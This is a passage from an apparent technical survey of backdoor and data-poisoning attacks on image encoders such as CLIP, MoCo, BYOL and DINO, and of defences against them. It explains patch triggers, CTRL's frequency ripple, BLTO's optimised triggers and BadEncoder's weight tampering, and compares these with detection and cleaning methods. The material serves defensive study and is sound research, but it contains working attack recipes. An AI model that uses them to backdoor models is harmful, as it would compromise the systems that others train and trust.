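$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

Here *q* is the embedding of the image being tested, *N_k(q)* is the set of its *k* nearest neighbours, and *d_k* is the distance from a point to its *k*-th nearest neighbour. The score is about 1 in a region of even density. If *d_k* is 0.9 for *q* and 0.6 for each of its neighbours, the score is 1.5, which makes the image more suspicious.

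Huang and colleagues report accuracy mainly as AUC, the probability that a random poisoned pair scores higher than a random clean one. Random guessing would give 50%. The table shows this score's AUC for some of their attacks on Conceptual Captions, along with the share of clean pairs a user would have to flag to catch 95% of the poison.

| Poison | AUC, ResNet-50 | AUC, vision transformer | Clean pairs flagged, ResNet-50 | Clean pairs flagged, vision transformer |
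|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, false captions | 99.86% | 96.42% | 0.25% | 22.91% |
| Patch, captions unchanged | 97.10% | 71.48% | 11.23% | 79.08% |
| Three triggers, several target classes | 98.74% | 86.16% | 4.36% | 56.07% |
| Targeted poisoning | 99.96% | 98.51% | 0.06% | 5.72% |

In the second row, the attacker puts the patch only on pictures whose captions already name the target class, so no caption is false. This poison is the hardest to detect with either encoder, although the attack succeeded only 19% of the time on the vision transformer. Because the ResNet-50 detects poison better, Huang and colleagues suggest using it to clean the data even if the final model has a different architecture.

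A detector with an AUC of 99.86% still raises many false alarms when poison is this rare. About 230 of the 2.3 million pairs carried the patch. To catch 95% of them, the detector must also flag about 5,700 clean pairs, or about 26 for every poisoned pair it catches. A flag is therefore not proof of an attack, but a developer can still delete every flagged pair.

They tested this by using a refined version of the score to remove the most suspicious 10% of pairs, then training a new model on the rest. The patch's attack success rate fell from 100% to 0%, and clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 17.0% to 16.2%. The success rate of targeted poisoning also fell from 100% to 0%, whereas RoCLIP and SafeCLIP, two earlier defences that alter the training procedure, left it at 100%. Removing suspicious pairs worked less well against two other attacks. The success rate was still 9.6% when the trigger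 was a photo filter and 15% for the mixture of three triggers with several targets.

Accuracy hardly dropped because many of the deleted pairs were useless. The highest-scoring images included placeholders that read "this image is no longer available", which websites had put in place of the original photographs. The captions in the list still described those photographs.

Scoring the 2.3 million pairs took about 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs. Two methods developed for labelled data took 4.1 and 11.2 hours on the same hardware. These times exclude training the first model. Each image is compared only with a random batch, so scoring time should grow in proportion to the size of the dataset. At the same speed, scoring the 5.5 billion links in Re-LAION-5B would take about 2,400 GPU-hours. Training a first model on that many pairs to identify which ones to delete would take more compute than the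 scoring.

The method also works less well when poison is common, because triggered images then have enough triggered neighbours to look normal. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the AUC fell to 63%, though using the 256th neighbour instead of the 16th restored it to 99.99%. On Conceptual 12M, the AUC for a patch with unchanged captions was 89.7%, lower than on the smaller dataset. *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) reports that the difference in density does not appear in backdoored contrastive encoders trained on images alone. Someone who downloads an encoder without its training data can't use this kind of screening and has to inspect the encoder itself.

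### An accidental backdoor

Huang and colleagues used the same scores to find the 798 birthday-cake pictures in Conceptual Captions. They ranked the original dataset, with no poison added, and checked the top of the list by hand. The pictures make up about 0.03% of the image-caption pairs the team had, three times the poisoning rate that was enough to plant a backdoor with a deliberate patch.

To test whether the cake patch reflected a real backdoor, they used the same search to look for a patch that would make their model classify images as a great white shark. Two attempts gave patches that worked 45% and 13% of the time, compared with 92% for the cake patch on the same model. This makes a real backdoor more likely, but the comparison was not quite even, because the cake search started from one of the cake pictures and the shark searches started from random pixels. The case is weaker for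 the public OpenCLIP model, because it was trained on Conceptual 12M and the count of 798 comes from the smaller dataset.

### Evidence of real attacks

No deliberate poisoning of a deployed image encoder appears to have been publicly documented by late 2026. Carlini and colleagues checked two datasets for split-view poisoning by looking for domains that had changed owners since the dataset's release and now served different images. In Conceptual Captions they found one such domain, which belonged to a reseller and returned an advertisement for every image. Two others looked suspicious at first, but their owners had not changed and had only re-encoded the images.

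By August 2022, 183 million images in LAION-400M had changed, across 4.2 million domains. The researchers could not investigate every domain, so they examined a few thousand, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious. Such a search would miss images that an attacker posted before the dataset was compiled, and it cannot cover the private datasets used to train many commercial models. The NSA's 2025 guidance calls split-view poisoning a viable threat because the 2023 research showed that the attack was cheap and that most datasets had no protection against it.

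## A patch pasted on unlabelled photographs

Most attacks on CLIP pair a picture with a false caption. Encoders such as MoCo and BYOL train on images alone, so an attacker can change only the pictures. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021) showed that this is enough to plant a backdoor. The paper assumes an attacker who posts images where a web crawler may collect them and who knows nothing about the victim's architecture or training settings.

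### How the attack works

The attacker picks a target category, say Rottweilers, and poisons only photographs of that category, pasting a small coloured square at a random position on each. The square is a random 4 × 4 grid of colours enlarged to 50 × 50 pixels. It covers about 5% of the image, ten times the share covered by the patch in Carlini and Terzis's attack on CLIP.

The victim trains an encoder on the whole collection without labels, then freezes it and trains a linear probe on a small set of clean, correctly labelled pictures. The probe works normally on ordinary images. At test time, the attacker pastes the same square on a picture of something else. If the attack succeeds, the probe labels that picture a Rottweiler, although nobody ever mislabelled a picture.

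### Results on ImageNet-100

Saha and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with about 127,000 training photographs. They put the trigger on about 650 photographs, half of those in the target class, for a poisoning rate of 0.5%. They did this for ten pairs of target and trigger, and trained the probe on 1% of the labelled photographs, or roughly 13 per class.

They then pasted the trigger on every validation picture and counted false positives, the pictures from other classes that the probe assigned to the target. With 50 validation pictures per class, there could be at most 4,950 false positives. The table gives averages over the ten pairs, and its last column shows the success rate when the probe had 10% of the labels instead of 1%.

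| Method | Clean accuracy | False positives, clean encoder | False positives, poisoned encoder | Attack success rate | With 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 50.1% | 23 | 461 | 9.3% | 12.2% |
| BYOL | 61.6% | 15 | 1,442 | 29.1% | 37.8% |
| MSF | 60.1% | 13 | 830 | 16.8% | 30.1% |
| Jigsaw | 20.2% | 47 | 58 | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| RotNet | 20.3% | 49 | 63 | 1.3% | 0.6% |

MSF extends BYOL by also pulling an image's embedding towards those of its nearest neighbours. The older methods Jigsaw and RotNet don't compare two views of an image. Jigsaw trains a network to put shuffled tiles back in order, and RotNet trains it to recognise how far an image has been rotated.

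The attack only partly succeeded. Even with BYOL, only three in ten triggered pictures ended up in the target class, and with MoCo v2 only one in ten did. But the poisoned encoders were as accurate as clean ones on ordinary pictures, and giving the probe ten times as many clean labels made the backdoor more effective for all three view-matching methods.

Success rates also varied widely among the pairs behind these averages. With BYOL, the success rate was 6% for vacuum cleaners and 74% for gas masks. With MSF, it was 51% for ambulances, but the attack had no effect for Rottweilers. Each target had its own trigger, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the category from that of the patch. Category and patch can't explain everything, because the ambulance pair, which had the highest success rate with MSF, reached only 2% with MoCo v2.

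### Methods that do not match views

Saha and colleagues attribute the resistance of Jigsaw and RotNet to neither method pulling two views of an image together. But these methods also produce much worse encoders. An encoder that can barely distinguish a Rottweiler from a laptop may not have learned enough about either to associate a trigger with it.

A later experiment gives some support to this second explanation. Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, tested a poisoned BYOL encoder at intervals during training, with Rottweilers as the target. After 20 epochs, its clean accuracy was 27% and the trigger caused 73 false positives, not many more than with Jigsaw or RotNet. After 60 epochs, accuracy had risen to 53% and false positives to 3,145. So a view-matching method can also look safe while its encoder is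 still poor.

Masked autoencoders, which reconstruct hidden parts of a picture, are a better comparison because they are accurate. In the 2021 experiment, the attack raised average false positives from 13 to 82 (1.7%), with clean accuracy around 64%. But a linear probe did badly on this encoder with so few labels, so Saha and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on the clean labelled pictures instead. They point out that fine-tuning may have weakened the backdoor.

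Tejankar and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning accounts for part of the difference. They poisoned MoCo v3, a version of MoCo for vision transformers, and found 1,709 false positives with a linear probe and 686 after fine-tuning the whole network. A poisoned masked autoencoder of the same architecture had 98 after fine-tuning, so a sevenfold gap remains between the two methods. The comparison is imperfect because the masked autoencoder's figure covers only four of the ten targets and its fine-tuning lasted 90 epochs instead of 30.

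### The trigger in one view only

MoCo v2 takes two random crops of each picture and trains the encoder to give them similar embeddings. Sometimes one crop contains the patch while the other shows only the dog, which could tie the patch to Rottweilers. To test this, Saha and colleagues changed the training so that one branch of the network received the poisoned picture and the other received the original, so the patch could never appear in both crops. The average number of false positives fell from 461 to 52, compared with 23 for a clean encoder.

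Perhaps the network had not learned to recognise the patch under these conditions. To test this, they added patched pictures from random categories, another 0.5% of the data, and let the patch appear in both views of those pictures. The count was 47. This control is less convincing than the first because the added pictures also pair the patch with other categories, which could weaken its link to the target.

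The test shows that pairs with the trigger in only one view are not enough to explain this attack. Saha and colleagues think the patch is easy to match because it looks the same in both views, and that the encoder associates it with the category it always accompanies. One-sided pairs can still help an attacker who designs images to produce them. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2025) placed a target picture beside a patched picture of something else, so that one crop would often contain the target and the other the patch. With about 650 such images in ImageNet-100, the attack succeeded 65% to 97% of the time, depending on the training method.

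### Less poison and more classes

Saha and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate for MoCo v2. At 1%, which meant putting the trigger on every training picture of the target class, the average rose to 1,683 false positives, or 34%. At 0.05%, or about 65 pictures, the poisoned encoder was hardly different from a clean one.

They then poisoned every Rottweiler in the full ImageNet, 0.1% of the training pictures. False positives rose from 52 to 1,013, which is only 2% of the 49,950 validation pictures from other classes. However, counting only Rottweilers understates the effect. The five classes that attracted the most false positives were all dog breeds, including Dobermans and Staffordshire bull terriers, so the trigger seems to have moved pictures towards dogs in general.

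An attacker could target such a broad group on purpose. In another run, Saha and colleagues patched a tenth of the pictures in each of ten cat classes, again 0.1% of the data. Five of the ten classes with the most false positives were cats, led by Egyptian cats with 1,538.

The attack's success may depend on the share of training pictures that are poisoned rather than their number. About 1,300 poisoned pictures gave a success rate of 34% in ImageNet-100 but 2% in a dataset ten times as large. The comparison is rough, because the larger dataset has many more dog breeds to divide the errors among and its result comes from a single pair of target and trigger. If success does depend on the share, an attacker would need about 8 million pictures to reach 0.5% of DINOv3's training set.

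The target class does not have to be in the victim's original data. Tejankar and colleagues added 700 patched photographs of one dish to ImageNet-100 and trained a BYOL encoder on the combined set. They then trained a probe to distinguish 101 kinds of food. Across four target dishes, the trigger made the probe classify an average of 63% of the pictures of other foods as the target dish.

### Distillation

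Saha and colleagues proposed a defence for a victim who has some clean, unlabelled pictures. The victim trains a new "student" encoder to imitate the poisoned "teacher" on those pictures only. For each picture, both networks compute its similarity to a random set of other pictures, and a softmax turns these similarities into probabilities. Training brings the student's probabilities close to the teacher's. The clean pictures never contain the trigger, so the student is never trained to copy the teacher's response to it.

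They tested this on MoCo v2 encoders with the stronger 1% poison. Distillation on a clean quarter of ImageNet-100 cut false positives from 1,683 to 38, but accuracy on clean pictures fell from 50.1% to 44.6%. With less clean data, the backdoor stayed weak but accuracy fell much further. They did not compare the student with an encoder trained from scratch on the same clean pictures, so it is unclear how much the victim gains by keeping the poisoned teacher.

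### PatchSearch

PatchSearch, the method that Tejankar and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for the poisoned pictures and needs no trusted data. The victim trains an encoder on the suspect collection, removes the pictures that PatchSearch flags, and trains again on the rest. The search has four steps:

1. It groups the embeddings of all training pictures into 1,000 clusters. Poisoned pictures tend to fall into the same cluster.
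2. For a given picture, it finds the region that contributes most to its place in the cluster and cuts out a 60 × 60 square there. It pastes this square on 1,000 other pictures and counts how many move to the same cluster. A piece of ordinary background moves few of them, and a trigger moves many.
3. It scores two random pictures from every cluster, drops the quarter of clusters with the lowest scores, and repeats until none remain. This requires scoring only about 6% of the pictures.
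4. It takes the 20 highest-scoring squares, pastes them on training pictures, and trains a small classifier to tell pictures with such a square from those without. The classifier then checks the whole collection.

For BYOL at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the classifier found 98% of the poisoned pictures. About four in ten of the 1,115 pictures it flagged were harmless, but it flagged less than 1% of the dataset. After retraining, false positives fell from 2,080 to 33, compared with 25 for an encoder trained without poisoned pictures.

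The next table compares both defences on MoCo v2 with 1% poison.

| Encoder | Trusted clean data | Clean accuracy | False positives with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | – | 49.9% | 23 |
| Poisoned, no defence | – | 50.1% | 1,683 |
| Distillation | 25% | 44.6% | 38 |
| Distillation | 10% | 38.3% | 45 |
| Distillation | 5% | 32.1% | 54 |
| PatchSearch | None | 49.4% | 50 |

PatchSearch keeps nearly all the accuracy but requires a second full training run. The search itself took 1.5 hours in a setup where training took 16. It depends on the first encoder having learned the backdoor well. With MoCo v2 at 0.5% poison, only about half of the 20 top-ranked pictures were poisoned, so Tejankar and colleagues used a MoCo v3 vision transformer to clean the data for MoCo v2. The method also assumes that the trigger is a patch smaller than the object in the picture. On a dataset with no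 poison, it still removed about 6,000 pictures.

Tejankar and colleagues also found that pasting a random piece of another picture onto each training image cut MoCo v3's false positives from 1,709 to 242 and raised clean accuracy from 70.6% to 75.6%. Pasting a black box instead had almost no effect on the backdoor. They believe the pasted pieces force the encoder to rely on the whole image rather than one small region. Combining this augmentation with PatchSearch cut the false positives to 19. As late as October 2026, *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* named PatchSearch as the work on removing poison from self-supervised training data.

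### Tests since 2025

The original attack has done better in later experiments. When Chen and colleagues repeated it for their 2025 paper, *Noisy Alignment*, the attack success rate was 51% for MoCo v2, 70% for BYOL and 34% for SimCLR. Their encoders trained for longer, and MoCo v2's clean accuracy was 68%, but the setups differ in too many ways to identify what caused the improvement. The attack success rate was 25% for an ordinary classifier trained with labels on the same poisoned pictures. On CIFAR-10, it was higher for the supervised classifier, at 81%, than for the contrastive encoders, at between 40% and 69%, so neither kind of training is consistently more vulnerable to this poison.

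For newer types of encoder, the evidence is less direct. In *The Platonic Defense* (2026), Chen, Dong and colleagues planted seven backdoors, including the 2021 one, in DINO, a forerunner of DINOv3. The average attack success rate on ImageNet was 99.2%. A defence that compares the suspect encoder's embeddings with those of two trusted encoders reduced it to 3.4%. However, they planted the backdoors by continuing to train a finished encoder on a small poisoned set, with an extra loss to preserve its normal behaviour. An attacker who only posts pictures on the web can't do that. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that poisons a DINO encoder's data from the start of training, or a follow-up to the masked-autoencoder results from 2021 and 2023.

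## Why augmentation-based training learns the trigger

The patch that Saha and colleagues used worked only some of the time, and they had only a hypothesis about why it worked. CTRL, short for "contrastive Trojan learning", is a better case for studying the cause. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*. They designed its trigger to survive augmentation and derived a formula for how training ties the trigger to the target class. As in the patch attack, the attacker poisons only pictures of that class, and the victim trains on them without labels.

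### A ripple in every crop

To add the trigger, the attacker separates a picture's brightness from its colour and changes only the colour, where people are less likely to notice. A discrete cosine transform rewrites each of the two colour channels as a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. The attacker strengthens two of these frequencies, numbers 15 and 31, and converts the result back into a picture, which now has a faint ripple of colour that repeats from edge to edge.

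Contrastive training uses random crops, which in these experiments could keep as little as a fifth of the picture. Many crops miss a patch in the corner, but every crop contains some of CTRL's ripple. When SimCLR was trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned, a patch in a fixed corner had an attack success rate of 10.5%, about the same as chance. The same kind of patch at random positions reached 33.2%, and CTRL reached 85.3%.

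Training also turned each view grey with a probability of 20%, which should erase the ripple because it exists only in the colour channels. Both views keep their colour in 64% of pairs, which was evidently enough for the model to learn the trigger.

### How matching two views ties the trigger to a class

Let *x* be a clean picture from the target class, say a truck, and *r* the trigger. The picture with the trigger is *x\**, and a plus sign marks a second augmented view. Li and colleagues assume that the encoder mixes the two ingredients linearly:

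$$f(x^*)=(1-\alpha)f(x)+\alpha f(r)$$

The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the trigger's share of the embedding. Training increases the similarity of the two views, which expands to

$$f(x^*)\cdot f(x^{*+})=(1-\alpha)^2f(x)\cdot f(x^+)+\alpha^2f(r)\cdot f(r^+)+\alpha(1-\alpha)\big[f(x)\cdot f(r^+)+f(r)\cdot f(x^+)\big]$$

The first term is large when the two views of the truck match, and the second is large when the two views of the trigger match. The last term, the cross term, is large when the trigger and truck embeddings point in the same direction. Training can therefore increase the total by moving the trigger's embedding towards those of trucks, even though no label connects them.

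A theorem turns this into a lower bound. It assumes that two views of the same picture have a dot product of at least 1 − ε, and that augmentation leaves the trigger's embedding unchanged. The first two terms can be at most (1 − α)² and α², so the cross term has to supply the rest, which gives

$$f(x)\cdot f(r)\geq 1-\frac{\epsilon}{2\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

Now the attacker puts the trigger on a picture from another class, say a cat *x̃*. The theorem also assumes that embeddings of unrelated pictures are at right angles on average, so the cat itself adds nothing to the similarity with trucks. Only the trigger's share remains:

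$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\tilde{x}^*)\cdot f(x)\big]\geq\alpha-\frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

For ε = 0.1, the bound is about 0.04 at α = 0.1. It peaks at 0.55 near α = 0.78, then falls to 0.40 at α = 0.9 and below zero at α = 0.95. A very faint trigger barely changes the cat's embedding, while a very strong one leaves so little of the truck in the poisoned pictures that training hardly connects the trigger to the truck.

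Since this is only a lower bound, its fall doesn't prove that the similarity falls. The assumption of linear mixing is a bigger problem. Li and colleagues say it holds approximately for some encoders, but the result also depends on not rescaling the mixture. An equal mix of two unit vectors at right angles has a length of 0.71, so its dot product with an identical copy is only 0.5. In the theorem, training can bring this close to 1 only by moving the truck and trigger embeddings together. Real contrastive training usually scales embeddings to length 1 before comparing them, so two identical mixtures have a dot product of 1 even if the truck and trigger embeddings stay at right angles. The derivation shows how the link could form, but measurements are needed to show that it does.

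### Measuring the overlap

Li and colleagues measured the overlap with an "entanglement ratio". They put the trigger on 1,000 test pictures from all classes and found each one's 100 nearest neighbours among augmented clean pictures. The ratio is the share of those neighbours that belong to the target class.

As they strengthened the trigger in both training and testing, the ratio rose from 0 to 100% and then fell back to 0. The attack success rate also rose and fell, but it fell later. They suggest that this is because triggered pictures can move some distance from the trucks before they leave the region that the classifier labels "truck". Against a classifier trained with labels, success rose to about 100% and stayed there however strong the trigger became.

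The paper's headline success rate of at least 99% requires a stronger trigger at test time than in training. By default, the attacker uses a strength of 50 in the poisoned pictures and 100 at test time. With the training strength fixed at 50, raising the test strength from 50 to 250 increased success on CIFAR-10 from 36% to 99%, though another experiment in the paper gives 67% at a test strength of 50. Raising the test strength leaves the trigger in the poisoned pictures as faint as before, but makes the picture submitted at test time easier to recognise as altered.

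The derivation is consistent with this result if α can differ between training and test time. The training value determines how closely the trigger is tied to trucks, and the test value determines how much of the cat's embedding comes from the trigger. With ε = 0.1 and a training α of 0.3, the bound is 0.23 when the test α is also 0.3, and 0.69 when the test α is 0.9.

### The same attack in other laboratories

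At the default strengths and a 1% poisoning rate, CTRL did much better than a randomly placed patch, but its success varied widely. SimSiam, like BYOL, trains without negatives.

| Dataset | Trigger | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CTRL | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 33.2% | 46.2% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | CTRL | 68.8% | 42.3% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Patch | 4.2% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
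| ImageNet-100 | CTRL | 20.4% | 37.9% | 39.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | Patch | 10.2% | 7.6% | 5.5% |

Results from later tests differ even more. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) both repeat the attack. The next table includes their SimCLR results, along with results from the *Noisy Alignment* paper by Chen and colleagues and the 2023 comparison of supervised and contrastive attacks by Li and colleagues.

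| Test | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Success, CIFAR-10 | Success, ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2022 | 80.5% | 85.3% | 20.4% |
| Li and colleagues, 2023 | 82.1% | 98.3% | 42.4% |
| Sun and colleagues | 89.8% | 32.2% | 46.6% |
| Chen and colleagues, with blur | 72.4% | 22.0% | 0.1% |
| Chen and colleagues, without blur | 69.1% | 81.1% | – |
| Dai and colleagues | About 80% | 97.9% | Near chance |

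Blur explains part of the disagreement. The original experiments left out this common augmentation, which smooths away fine ripples. When Sun and colleagues added blur to SimSiam training on ImageNet-100, CTRL's success rate fell from 35.6% to 1.0%. Chen and colleagues found that removing it on CIFAR-10 made the attack much more effective with all four training methods they tried. They used 2,500 poisoned images in that experiment, which is 5% of the dataset, although their paper reports the rate as 0.5%.

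Sun and colleagues did not use blur in their main test. They attribute their low CIFAR-10 result to a better training setup, which produced a more accurate encoder. They also used a SimCLR temperature of 0.2, compared with 0.5 in the original work. Dai and colleagues found that CTRL failed completely with MoCo v2 on CIFAR-10 and suspect the cause is MoCo v2's momentum mechanism, a second encoder that is updated slowly. But in 2023 Li and colleagues measured a success rate of 89.1% with the original MoCo, which has the same mechanism.

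### Is the trigger simply easy to learn?

Saha and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation for their patch attack, which is that the encoder easily learns to detect the patch and associates it with the class it always accompanies. Like the entanglement account, this explanation requires the trigger to be visible in both views, so the one-view test from the last section doesn't distinguish between the two.

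Patch size does. If easy detection were enough, a bigger patch should work at least as well. In 2023, Li and colleagues pasted square patches of different widths at random positions on CIFAR-10 pictures, which are 32 pixels wide, and measured the attack success rate:

| Patch width | Share of picture | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.1% | 9.8% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| 5 pixels | 2.4% | 57.0% | 34.6% | 45.6% |
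| 10 pixels | 9.8% | 0.1% | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| 15 pixels | 22.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 20 pixels | 39.1% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

With the largest patches, the attack's success rate fell far below the 10% expected by chance. The patch still changed the embeddings, but moved them away from the target class. Saha and colleagues' hypothesis may explain how the encoder learns to detect a patch. But to link the patch to a class, the encoder must also respond to the object underneath.

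Li and colleagues tested this by estimating how much information about the original picture remains in its embedding after they add the trigger. In supervised attacks, this information quickly dropped to a minimum as the trigger grew stronger, while the success rate stayed near 100%. A supervised model can learn the trigger from the poisoned pictures and objects from the clean ones. In contrastive attacks, the success rate peaked while some of the information remained, then collapsed as the trigger dominated. The contrastive encoder needs both the trigger and the object in the same poisoned pictures, because the trigger connects these pictures with one another and the object connects them with the rest of their class.

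In the supervised attacks, the loss on poisoned pictures fell faster than the loss on clean ones, in some cases almost to zero within a few epochs. Under contrastive training, the two losses fell at about the same pace, which is one reason detectors designed for supervised backdoors do badly against contrastive ones. Li and colleagues take the similar pace as a sign that the encoder learns the trigger and the objects together.

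The similar losses are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because an encoder might detect the trigger early without a sharp drop in the loss. Under the contrastive loss, recognising the trigger helps the encoder distinguish a poisoned image from clean ones but not from other poisoned ones.

A test of the encoder's layers supports their interpretation more directly. They cut the network off at different depths and trained a classifier on the output at each depth. Clean accuracy rose from 64.5% at the earliest cut to 83.1% at the last, while attack success rose from 15.2% to 86.4%. If the backdoor depended only on a simple visual feature, it should have worked well at the earlier cuts too.

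They also measured overlap from the other direction, by counting how many neighbours of clean target-class pictures carried the trigger. For MoCo on CIFAR-100, about 31% did, roughly the same share as came from the target class itself. In supervised models, poisoned pictures were no closer to the target class than pictures of any other class were. Supervised training had given poisoned and target-class pictures the same label without bringing their embeddings together.

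### Fitting the trigger to the training

Sun and colleagues agree that a successful backdoor brings triggered pictures close to the target class, but they argue that a fixed trigger does this poorly. Contrastive training also pushes the embeddings of different pictures apart, which is called uniformity. This includes the poisoned pictures of trucks, so training works against the similarity that their shared trigger gives them. During SimCLR training on CIFAR-10, neither CTRL nor the patch brought triggered pictures very close to the target class.

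The effect can be incomplete. In results from Dai and colleagues, the patch moved pictures of various classes closer together, but few reached the target class. Its success rate in a MoCo v2 encoder was only about 13%, but pasting it on the pictures increased their average similarity by 0.054, compared with 0.024 in an encoder trained on a different dataset.

Sun and colleagues therefore optimise the trigger for the training it has to survive. Their attack, BLTO, uses a small network *g* to draw a different faint pattern on each picture, changing no colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 255. Two loops alternate:

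1. The inner loop trains a stand-in for the victim's encoder on a dataset that includes target-class pictures with the current trigger.
2. The outer loop keeps that encoder fixed and adjusts *g* so that any picture with the trigger gets an embedding close to those of clean target-class pictures, even after augmentation.

Written as one problem, with ψ for the weights of *g* and θ for those of the stand-in encoder, this is

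$$\max_{\psi}\;\mathbb{E}\;\mathrm{sim}\Big(f_\theta\big(t_1(g_\psi(x))\big),\,f_\theta\big(t_2(x_r)\big)\Big)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta=\arg\min_{\theta'}L\big(D\cup g_\psi(x_r);\theta'\big)$$

Here *x* is a picture from the clean dataset *D*, *x_r* is a target-class picture, *t₁* and *t₂* are random augmentations, and *L* is the contrastive loss. The attacker regularly restarts the stand-in from scratch to avoid settling on a poor solution. The attacker doesn't need to know which method the victim will use.

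With a stand-in model trained by SimSiam, BLTO succeeded 85% to 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 96% to nearly 100% on ImageNet-100 against victims trained with SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam. Adding blur did not weaken the attack. Without the inner loop, which simulates the victim's training, success on CIFAR-10 fell to 72% for SimCLR, 60% for BYOL and 17% for SimSiam. Removing the outer loop left success close to chance. The poisoned images also stayed closer together during the victim's training than they did with the fixed triggers, as expected from the uniformity argument.

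Chen and colleagues found that BLTO's trigger also worked on clean encoders 80% to 90% of the time, because the pattern itself carries features of the target class. After correcting for this, they attribute only 9 to 18 percentage points of the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to the poisoning, and 23 to 47 on ImageNet-100. Most of BLTO's success on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from truck features in the trigger that any encoder would detect. Sun and colleagues report a rate of about 10% for clean encoders, which is hard to reconcile with Chen's result unless they measured it with a different trigger or none.

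Separate evidence suggests that uniformity can weaken a backdoor. Chen and colleagues tracked an attack that places the trigger beside the target object. With MoCo v2 and BYOL, its success rate reached 60% to 80% within the first 50 to 100 epochs, then often declined. They saw a similar trend for CTRL and suspect that uniformity weakens the association between the trigger and the target late in training.

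### What the encoder has to ignore

The *Noisy Alignment* paper, from 2025, adds another reason why simple triggers fail. Chen and colleagues split the embedding of a triggered picture into a part of length *p* that points towards the target class and a remainder of length *q* at right angles to it. Its similarity to the target is then

$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{p^2+q^2}}$$

An attack can increase the similarity by making *p* larger or *q* smaller. If both are 0.5, the similarity is 0.71, and halving *q* raises it to 0.89. When the trigger is on a picture of a panda, much of *q* comes from the panda. An attacker who puts the trigger only on target-class pictures teaches the encoder to associate the trigger with that class, but doesn't teach it to ignore the panda.

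To test this, they took control of the training and matched triggered pictures of other classes with pictures of the target class. Attack success was 96% to 99% on ImageNet-100 with all four training methods, but only 69% to 80% on CIFAR-10. Controlling the training gave no advantage on CIFAR-10, where their practical attack with side-by-side pictures did about as well or better.

*Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (October 2026) still gives invariance as the basic mechanism, in which the encoder can learn a trigger as a stable cue if it persists across views. This explanation fits encoders trained only on images better than CLIP, where a triggered image has to match a sentence but not necessarily other images. *InverTune* (2025) found that triggered images in a CLIP model backdoored with the BadCLIP attack of Liang and colleagues formed their own cluster without moving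 closer to images of the target class. *BadCLIP++* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, the embeddings of triggered images contract towards a single point near the target class. The proof relies on two loss terms that the attacker minimises while designing the trigger, so it doesn't explain why an ordinary patch works.

### How much poison it takes

In Li and colleagues' 2023 results, whether supervised or self-supervised learning is more vulnerable depends on the dataset, although they concluded from CTRL that the two are about equally vulnerable. On CIFAR-10, two attacks on supervised training that left all labels correct succeeded 67% and 32% of the time, while the spectral trigger succeeded 62% to 98% of the time against contrastive training. On ImageNet-100, the attacks on supervised training succeeded 98% and 84% of the time, and those on contrastive training 42% to 48%.

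All these experiments also poisoned a far larger share of the data than the attacks on CLIP did. CTRL poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 of its 50,000 images. At 0.1%, it succeeded against SimCLR about 24% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The patch backdoor in CLIP worked about half the time at 0.01%, with 300 poisoned pairs among 3 million. None of these CTRL tests used a dataset that large, and Saha and colleagues' patch attack weakened badly when they moved it from ImageNet-100 to the full ImageNet.

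Noisy Alignment is more reliable than CTRL, but its poisoned images are more conspicuous. In tests by Dai and colleagues, again at 1%, it succeeded at least 88% of the time on CIFAR-10 and about 85% to 100% of the time on ImageNet-100. Its poisoned images are collages, with a structural similarity to the originals of 0.12 to 0.22, where 1 means identical. CTRL's images scored 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on ImageNet-100, where CTRL almost completely failed.

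## BadEncoder: a malicious encoder offered for download

The attackers described so far could only add to the training data and had to hope that training would plant the backdoor. Someone who distributes a finished encoder can change its weights directly and test the result before anyone downloads it. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) describes how to do this and considers two attackers. One is a company that plants a backdoor in an encoder it trained. The other is a third party who takes somebody else's clean encoder, adds a backdoor and republishes the file, for example on GitHub. Neither sees the victim's labelled pictures or interferes with the training of the victim's classifier.

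### Reference inputs and the shadow dataset

The attacker starts with a clean encoder and two sets of pictures. The reference inputs are a few pictures of the attacker's target class, such as photographs of trucks from the internet, and one is often enough. The shadow dataset is a larger collection of unlabelled pictures that represent what the encoder will later process. A company can use its own training data for this, but a third party may have to use other pictures.

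Let *f* be the clean encoder, *f′* the tampered one, *x* a shadow picture, *r* a reference input and *b* the trigger. Starting from the weights of *f*, the attacker uses gradient descent to minimise

$$L=L_0+\lambda_1L_1+\lambda_2L_2$$

with

$$L_0=-\mathrm{mean}\;\mathrm{sim}\big(f'(x\oplus b),f'(r)\big)$$

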